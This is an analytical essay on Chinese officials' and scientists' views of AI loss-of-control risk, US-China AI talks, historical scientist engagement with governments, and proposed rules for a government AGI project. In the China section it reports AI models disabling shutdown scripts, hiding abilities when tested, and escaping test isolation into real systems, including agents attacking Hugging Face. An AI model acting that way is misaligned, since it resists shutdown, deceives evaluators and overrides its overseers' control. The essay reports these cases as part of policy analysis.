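Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the particular danger that each official describes matters more than the word.

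In October 2018, Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, that AI had to be "safe, reliable and controllable". He repeated the phrase at a Politburo study session in April 2025, so it isn't evidence that recent models had alarmed him. But in 2025 he also asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. In the same speech he stressed self-reliance and practical applications.

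State media mentioned "loss of control" after another study session for the top leadership, according to *AI Safety in China #25* (February 2026), from the research group Concordia AI's newsletter. In July Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time and said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He leads the party, the state and the armed forces, so he could order a halt himself.

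Ding Xuexiang, the senior vice-premier, also has real power as head of the party commission that oversees science and technology. In January 2025 he warned the World Economic Forum at Davos about unrestrained competition in AI. *AI Safety in China #19* listed the speech first among that season's developments. But he was addressing foreigners, and a call for restraint suits a country that is behind in AI. Li Qiang, who runs the government, used his speech at the Shanghai conference in 2025 mainly to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization.

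The most detailed official account of the danger is the AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee TC260 has published three editions under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet and AI regulator. In the first edition, published in September 2024, the committee said nobody could rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. A year later it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

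TC260 presented the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026 at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework no longer treats the danger as only a future one. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that hid their abilities once they noticed a test, and models that broke out of isolation into real outside systems to raise their test scores. This last behaviour closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The framework also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may fail to predict or control how fast this goes.

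TC260 separates this danger from content control. It lists illegal output under user attacks and bad training data, but puts AI that deceives testers or seizes permissions under a separate heading for behaviour that departs from what people expect. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips. It calls innovation the "first task" of governance, although the same sentence gives development and safety equal weight.

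Companies do not have to follow the framework, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) said of the second edition, though it suggested that the edition might preview later standards and regulations. The binding rules have mostly concerned content. Since 2023, providers of public chatbots have had to assess their models before launch, mainly to stop them producing politically sensitive material. Chinese regulators still concentrate on politically sensitive content and information security rather than on loss of control, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new duties, as *AI Safety in China #23* noted.

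The 2023 rules also exempt models that developers do not offer to the public. A state laboratory could therefore train a very powerful model for internal use without going through the process required of a company that offers a shopping assistant to the public. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on Chinese AI rules, says they do not require regular attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour in frontier models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises the system as depending mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

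AI agents have begun to change this. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and identified "operational loss of control" as a risk. Officials are also drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, which would be the world's first, according to Brian Tse of Concordia AI, quoted in Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance over models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. Her warning is more useful than a professor's because her agency can write rules for companies and punish them.

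Other officials see the danger differently. That September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about the threat that American models such as Mythos posed to Chinese infrastructure, so his concern was a rival's use of AI as a weapon. A large state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon (*AI Safety in China #24*).

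### The scientists who warned

Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has given the starkest warnings. In July 2024 he told the Shanghai conference that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He helps convene meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements on these risks. Yao runs an institute and an AI college at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which trained many of the people now leading Chinese AI companies. Xi has praised his work in a public letter. Yao has influence and a university budget, but no authority over other organisations' training runs.

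Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who now heads another Tsinghua institute, signed the May 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He was also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the same statement and has warned the UN Security Council about the risk of extinction from AI. He directs a small Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models, and sits on a national committee that advises on AI governance.

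Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua who advises the State Council, chaired the expert group that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. The norms included keeping AI under human control, so some in official circles were concerned about this before ChatGPT was released. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, led work on similar principles in 2019. Both can put their views to officials, but neither decides what a laboratory builds.

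Zhou Bowen comes closest to having both a concern for safety and the authority to act on it. He directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so he controls staff and computers, and he has argued since 2024 that safety should advance as fast as capability. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he also chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in 2026, where he has urged colleagues to anticipate frontier risks. He was previously an executive at the online retailer JD.com, and public sources don't show whether his views on safety influenced his appointment in Shanghai. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's director, also came from industry and is better known for his work on models than for warning about them.

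China therefore fits the pattern that the British and American cases suggest. People with prior concern about AGI safety advise or do research, while those with the power to stop a project rose through the party or industry.

### Evidence of practice

In February 2025 several of these advisers launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris, as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Singer and colleagues trace it to a few well-connected experts who had watched those institutes start at Bletchley and wanted something similar. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory. In its founding document, CnAISDA calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that might cause a catastrophe. It addressed the subject more directly than France or India did when they announced their own institutes that January.

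But CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers, reports that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget. An official from the state planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it. Singer and colleagues suspect the government did so mostly to get a seat in international talks, though the experts seem sincerely worried.

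The association's members do more than the association itself. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a method for managing frontier risks, together with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered deception and the spread of dangerous weapons, and used testing software from the British institute. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry, has since widened its safety benchmark to include frontier risks. CAICT invites companies to register for its evaluations, so a company that expected a bad result could presumably stay away.

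Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown too. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 technical papers a month in the six months before May 2024, and credited 11 groups with a substantial share of them (*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024)). That was a respectable number for a field that had barely existed in China a few years earlier, but the count doesn't show how many of the results affected a model before release.

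The companies' record is weaker. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024, but DeepSeek was not among the signatories when CnAISDA repeated the exercise in July 2025. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that had signed similar international commitments in Seoul had kept them by then, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. Asia Society found in 2026 that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with rules rather than as a research priority of their own. Some of its interviewees blamed American chip restrictions, which leave less computing power for testing.

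Chinese developers showed signs of more caution later in 2026. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* report that ByteDance set up a safety department and that a new model, GLM-5.3, was released in stages. They also report that protection against loss of control had stagnated across the models Concordia tests, while protection against misuse had improved. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, so Chinese developers face the same problem as American ones. There is no publicly known case of Chinese officials delaying a training run because they feared losing control of the model.

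### The dialogue with the United States

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks then stopped until Trump visited China in May 2026, when the two governments agreed to start a regular dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* says AI got only "a light touch" at that summit.

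The US and China went further at a second summit in September, agreeing to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their official announcements are almost identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI" (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

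Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi's broader request that the two countries ensure AI "remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Trump told other Pacific leaders the same day that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, and officials still had to settle how the incident channel would work.

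Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China will not negotiate in good faith about AI safety. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he recommends a narrow dialogue and the strictest possible chip controls. Chinese reactions that September give his view some support. When Amodei called for a slower pace, *China Daily* dismissed the idea as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

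But TC260 published its warnings about runaway models on the same day as that editorial, and the next day the foreign ministry called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). Chinese officials can believe in the danger and still suspect that Americans are using it to stay ahead. An incident channel makes sense between governments that distrust each other, because each would want to know whether an attack came from the other's army or from an AI agent acting without orders.

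Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a practical obstacle in both the United States and China, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". The people who know how to test frontier models seldom have the power to make decisions, and those who do often can't judge the tests. The United States has also put BAAI on a trade blacklist, which discourages American researchers from talking to some of the Chinese specialists they would most need.

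### Fast orders and slow warnings

China's political system could make a government AI programme either safer or more dangerous. If Xi became convinced that a model threatened to escape control, he could act without a new law or the consent of shareholders. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a huge payments company, two days before trading was due to begin, and in 2021 they limited children to three hours of online games a week. Regulators already examine chatbots before launch, and they could add tests for deception or self-copying much faster than Congress could create a similar review process.

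The same hierarchy can keep the leader from hearing what he needs to know. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new disease, and police reprimanded him four days later for spreading rumours. Local officials played down the outbreak for weeks before the government sealed off the city of 11 million people on 23 January, a more drastic step than almost any other government could have taken. A delay of weeks might be too long to contain an AI that could copy itself to other machines.

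Yao's speeches show that scientists in China can talk about human extinction in public. But he was warning about AI in general, and a researcher who reported that a particular state laboratory had lost control of its model would be accusing powerful people of failure. This is more worrying because the rules, as Zhang Linghan describes them, rely on researchers to report promptly. American companies have hidden bad news too, but OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public because the victim announced it, and a Chinese victim might be a state body with orders to keep quiet.

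Xi has led China since 2012, so nobody knows whether official concern about controlling AI would survive a new leader. It is also unclear whether the armed forces are training a frontier model, what the Politburo hears about AI in private, or whether anyone below Xi could stop a project on safety grounds. Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about a rival's abilities and intentions is more dangerous than the arrival of AGI itself. If she is right, an American president who wrongly assumed that China had a secret AGI programme might start one, and Chinese leaders could then decide to do the same.

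## Whether people worried about AGI should engage with governments

People who fear AGI might help to start such a race themselves. Anyone who warns a government that AGI could escape human control also tells it that AGI would be very powerful, and officials may act only on the second point. This is the central difficulty with engagement, which here means briefing, advising, working for or lobbying a government about AGI and its risks. Scientists have faced it before. A letter from worried physicists in 1939 helped to start the American nuclear weapons programme, and a worried biologist helped to end the country's biological weapons programme in 1969, though popular accounts somewhat exaggerate the influence of both.

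### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

On 12 July 1939 Leo Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, drove to Long Island to see Albert Einstein. German chemists had reported the fission of uranium that January, and Szilard feared that Germany would use it to make a bomb. Einstein told them the possibility had never occurred to him. At first they only wanted to warn the Belgians, whose colony in the Congo had the best uranium ore. Then Szilard found a way to reach President Roosevelt through Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president.

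In the letter he signed on 2 August, Einstein told Roosevelt that physicists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction soon. He said a bomb was conceivable but much less certain, and that a single bomb carried into a port by boat might destroy the whole port. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

Sachs saw the president on 11 October. He read the letter aloud to him and added his own comments on the danger of such research in German hands (Library of Congress, 2020). By Sachs's account, Roosevelt was unconvinced until the next morning, when Sachs told him how Napoleon had turned away an inventor who offered him steamships for an invasion of England. Roosevelt set up a committee, which approved $6,000 for uranium and graphite.

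The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) credits the letter with leading to the Manhattan Project. In *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the outcome would have been very different without it. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and by early 1941 his committee had produced mostly reports and thought a bomb unlikely any time soon. The push came from Britain, where two physicists in Birmingham had calculated in March 1940 that a bomb might need less than 10 kilograms of pure uranium-235. Earlier estimates had run to tons. In 1941 Mark Oliphant brought the British conclusions to America, and Vannevar Bush took over the uranium work and sped it up.

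The dates support Wellerstein, since more than two years passed between Sachs's visit and the full-scale effort. He says the letter became famous because the government slipped copies of it into its official history of the bomb after the war, which made the project look like the idea of a celebrated pacifist. Einstein disliked the credit. According to Discover's *Chain Reaction*, he told *Newsweek* that he "never would have lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail.

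So the letter got the physicists a hearing and a little money, but a technical finding that the bomb was feasible did more to persuade the government to build it. If AGI is similar, a general warning is less likely to start a race than convincing evidence that somebody could build it soon. Szilard is also an imperfect example of a warning that backfired, because he feared a rival's bomb, asked for government support, and got it. His failure came in 1945, when his petition for restraint never reached the president. Officials had accepted his reason for starting, but he had no way to make them stop once that reason no longer applied.

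### Meselson and biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent the summer of 1963 at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency asked him to study nuclear weapons in Europe, but he said he knew nothing about them and studied chemical and biological weapons instead. In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls visiting Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre, where a colonel showed him a seven-storey building with fake windows. It was for making anthrax spores, which the colonel said would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

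Meselson thought the best argument against biological weapons was that they were cheap. America could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had good reason not to introduce a cheap substitute that anybody could copy. He spent the next six years making this case. He wrote papers for officials, got to know young congressional assistants, who were easy to meet because they always wanted ideas for their bosses, and encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition.

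President Nixon then chose Henry Kissinger, a friend of Meselson's from Harvard, as his national security adviser. When the two friends ran into each other at Boston airport, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defence.

The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) gives the airport meeting a prominent place in its account. But declassified papers in Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001) show that officials were already moving towards giving up biological weapons. According to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for an immediate review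 in April 1969. He expected growing criticism of the programme. The president's science advisers had recommended giving up the weapons and destroying the stocks, and by November Laird himself wanted to keep only defensive research.

Nixon also had political reasons. He was being criticised for using herbicides in Vietnam, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that he wanted to convince poorer countries that biological weapons were not worth having, which is close to Meselson's argument. Meselson probably didn't change the government's direction in 1969, but he gave people who were already uneasy a good reason to renounce biological weapons completely.

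Meselson's influence is easier to see in what happened next. Nixon's decision had not settled whether to give up toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but that chemists may also be able to make. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them, the State Department wanted to give them up, and Kissinger proposed giving up only those made by living organisms. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates Meselson's paper on toxins to January 1970. The paper covered the military details and had a section on the president's credibility, which quoted a newspaper editorial asking how Nixon could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism".

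In February Nixon chose a complete ban. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that only the section on credibility had mattered to the president. This account relies on Meselson's memory of Kissinger's remark, though Meselson also says that Kissinger's copy survives, covered in an assistant's notes.

Nixon wasn't giving up much, since the Joint Chiefs thought only one of the toxins in stock deserved further research. Even so, the CIA secretly kept a small store of toxins and germs, including 100 grams of anthrax, until a Senate committee exposed it in 1975. The Soviet Union suspected that America had never stopped, and ran a large programme of its own.

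Some of Meselson's argument carries over to AGI. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them, so a government that builds AGI might be arming its enemies. But in 1969 the president had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and his advisers told him that biological weapons had limited military value, which few officials believe about AI.

### Should anyone talk about the race?

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing future suffering, wrote in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) that he expected governments to take control of advanced AI eventually and wanted them to cooperate. A friend pointed out that publicising the danger of an arms race might make governments start one sooner.

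Tomasik quoted a report by the philosopher David Chalmers that gave the friend some support. Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American army's academy, whether the government might try to prevent the creation of AI more intelligent than people. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. They had understood the warning and still concluded that America should go ahead, so explaining the danger more clearly would not have changed their minds.

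Still, Tomasik's gut feeling was that talking about arms races was not too risky. Films had already made the idea of very powerful AI familiar, and governments can't design inspections or limits for a technology they don't understand. People who study other arms races rarely worry about discussing them, although he admitted that those who do worry would keep quiet. He also thought that governments which considered the problem decades in advance would have time to negotiate before any of them fell far behind. If discussing AI arms races did prove too risky, people could promote international cooperation without mentioning AI.

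Tomasik's argument about familiarity is stronger now than when he made it, but his argument about time mostly no longer applies. In 2013 a country could delay without losing much, because most research was public and AGI seemed far away. An official who first hears the warning today may believe the race will be over in a few years. Tomasik also mentioned the unilateralist's curse. If many people each decide separately whether to reveal something dangerous, the most optimistic of them will reveal it, even if all the others think it unwise. Someone planning to brief a minister on a sensitive finding could therefore ask several well-informed colleagues first and treat their objections as evidence.

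In *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy* (Leung and Baum 2018), Jade Leung, then at Oxford, and Seth Baum, who runs a think tank on global catastrophes, debated engaging with American security agencies. Leung urged great caution. She thought the agencies were more capable of acquiring or building dangerous AI than people assumed. She saw no precedent for the agencies absorbing a long-term warning, but many cases of them asking how a technology could give their country an advantage. She could imagine several harmful conversations with them for each useful one.

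Baum replied that officials working on AI had already heard that it might take over the world, since the idea had been in the headlines for years. Most dismissed it or thought it too far off to bother with. He therefore talked to them about AI that behaves unpredictably and causes unintended harm, and he liked to begin with nuclear weapons, which they already treated very cautiously. For example, the air force was planning a bomber that could fly without a crew, but expected to keep people on board for nuclear missions in case something went wrong.

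Everybody can agree with Baum's message, which makes it safe but also weak. He admitted that officials might not do much about it. The Pentagon, for example, can refuse to let software fly its nuclear bombers and still hurry to use the newest models everywhere else.

The two were closer than they sounded. Leung conceded that information about risk does little harm even in the wrong hands, because belligerent officials will ignore it. She doubted whether outsiders could choose the right listeners, and whether a message would reach decision-makers intact. She later joined a government as chief technology officer of the British institute, so she evidently didn't regard her caution as a permanent rule.

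Seth Herd, in the 2025 essay where he called security thinkers more farsighted than politicians, suggested that persuading governments of AGI's power might be useful because they would then try to control it. They could begin informally, by sending a few people to ask the leading laboratories about their progress, and he thought existing laws on exporting military technology would let them go much further. With fewer projects, there would be fewer chances for one to go wrong. America and China might even work together to keep AGI from everyone else, as the Americans and Soviets did with nuclear weapons.

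Herd did not say that people should do this. He thought government control could also worsen the race and put too much power in a few hands, and he distinguished between alerting officials to AGI's power and alerting them to the danger of losing control of it. Someone who did only the first would be gambling that the people in charge would be careful, since a single reckless project might well be more dangerous than several careful ones.

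### What changed in 2026

Officials already know that AI is powerful, so researchers who keep quiet to avoid giving them the idea achieve very little. A commission advising Congress has already asked for an AGI project. The heads of AI companies brief Congress, and the Associated Press reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026. Some of the industry's employees have also petitioned the US government.

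Specific claims can still do damage. The calculation in Birmingham mattered because it made a distant possibility look like a practical weapon. An unpublished method for training better models, or a confident but mistaken report that China is a year from AGI, might have a similar effect. People who brief governments can be open about the control problem and still be careful with such claims.

But if officials have already heard the warning, repeating it will also do less good. Those who were easy to persuade may have been persuaded by now. The remaining sceptics often distrust the messenger, as David Sacks and *China Daily* did when the warnings came from Anthropic. A company head who describes the danger of his product is also advertising its power. This is less true of employees and not true of independent researchers, so their evidence may persuade officials who have stopped listening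 to the companies.

### The invented sum, continued

The earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, gave a 38 per cent chance of ending up with a concerned leader. If engagement raised the share of unconcerned appointees who become concerned in office from 30 to 45 per cent, that chance would rise to 51 per cent: the 11 per cent who were concerned when appointed, plus 45 per cent of the remaining 89.

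Suppose also that a programme goes well 70 per cent of the time under a concerned leader and 40 per cent of the time otherwise. The gain from engagement is

(*a* − *b*)(1 − *q*)Δ*c* = 0.30 × 0.89 × 0.15 = 0.04

where *a* and *b* are those two chances of success, *q* is the 11 per cent, and Δ*c* is the rise from 30 per cent to 45. The programme's overall chance of going well rises by 4 points, from about 51 per cent to 55.

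If real, that is a large benefit for a few years of meetings, but it would be easy to lose. If the meetings also led the government to start earlier or move faster, and this lowered both chances of success by 4 points, to 66 and 36 per cent, the overall figure would fall back to 51. Nobody can forecast the effects of a briefing accurately enough to rule that out.

The gain also depends on how much difference a leader makes. If a concerned leader raised the chance of success only from 40 per cent to 50, perhaps because the organisation ignored its leader or the technical problem was too hard, engagement would add a little over 1 percentage point. The calculation also assumes that the programme would exist anyway. If engagement caused a government to set one up, the right comparison would be with how the private companies would have done without it.

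### Leaders, staff and rules

Persuading leaders in office had the largest effect in the calculation, and Meselson's example suggests how to do it. He worked on the problem for years before he had a friend in the White House, and he had his papers ready when the chance came. He asked Nixon for a decision that would require the president to give up little, and he offered a reason that Nixon cared about.

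But a persuaded leader may leave office, or may reason as the people at West Point did. A president who comes to believe that AGI could destroy everyone, but also that China will build it regardless, might spend more on safety yet still speed up development. A briefing would do more good if it offered an alternative, such as a plan for using part of an American lead to test systems properly.

Supplying the government with staff is slower, but it leaves the government with people who can recognise a warning. Britain got its institute's scientists this way. Baum advises people who want to be useful to learn an agency's work in detail. He learned, for instance, that better AI helps fighter planes much more than the slow bombers that carry nuclear weapons, and he found that officials treated him as one of their own because he knew such things.

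The objection to engaging is that capable people help a programme succeed whether or not anyone listens to them. Szilard and many others who had misgivings about the bomb helped to build it. A worried researcher who joins a state AGI project could make it faster and more respectable, then discover that they have no power to delay anything. Before accepting, they could ask which decisions they could block, who could overrule them, and what they would be allowed to tell Congress afterwards. Joining a testing body is less of a problem. Governments may also reject such recruits, as the Commerce Department did within days of hiring Collin Burns.

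If people could agree on the rules before a project began, less would depend on who led it. In the earlier calculation, rules that raised the chance of success under an unconcerned leader from 40 per cent to just over 46 would add the same 4 points as the persuasion, without changing anyone's mind. Hastings-Woodhouse sets out what such rules might say. Any technical worker who thought a model was becoming dangerous could have its training stopped at once, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt it. The request would go to one senior colleague, who would stay away from the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from higher up, and the board would have the final say.

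The project would also have fixed checkpoints, for example before a training run, before staff used a new model in their own research, and before the model got access to more systems. At each one the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed, so the burden of proof would fall on those who wanted to go ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

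She wants technical experts to be full members of the board with binding votes, whereas the Interim Committee's four scientists only gave advice in 1945. Her experts would be appointed much like the members of the safety board for the government's nuclear weapons plants, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no party holding more than three of the five seats. Unlike that board, hers could order a halt, so it would be an independent safety authority if its members stayed outside the project's chain of command.

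She acknowledges several weaknesses. An employee could use the right to stop training for sabotage, though requiring senior approval after about an hour would limit the damage. A board with so much authority would itself concentrate power, so she would confine it to technical safety and leave strategy and diplomacy to others. It is also hard to say who counts as an expert. In one survey she cites, most of the 111 AI experts had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A president could fill the board with distinguished researchers who had never thought about the control problem without the Senate noticing.

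A more basic objection is that rules still depend on persuasion. Somebody has to convince Congress to pass them, and a later Congress could suspend them if it thought China was about to win. A detailed design for a safe government project might also make the project seem more practical, which would bring back the original difficulty. Even so, convincing Congress once, before a crisis, is probably easier than convincing each new leader during one, and the law would bind leaders who had never heard the argument.

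One of her proposals is for a national laboratory to develop ways to check whether countries are obeying a limit on AI, for instance by monitoring energy use to detect secret training runs. This work could start without any AGI project, and it would need less secrecy than building the models, so foreign researchers could take part. Officials could support it without first agreeing on how dangerous AGI is. The research might fail, and officials who distrust China might never use the results. But if it succeeded, a president who wanted to stop developing AGI could offer China a way to check compliance as well as a promise.
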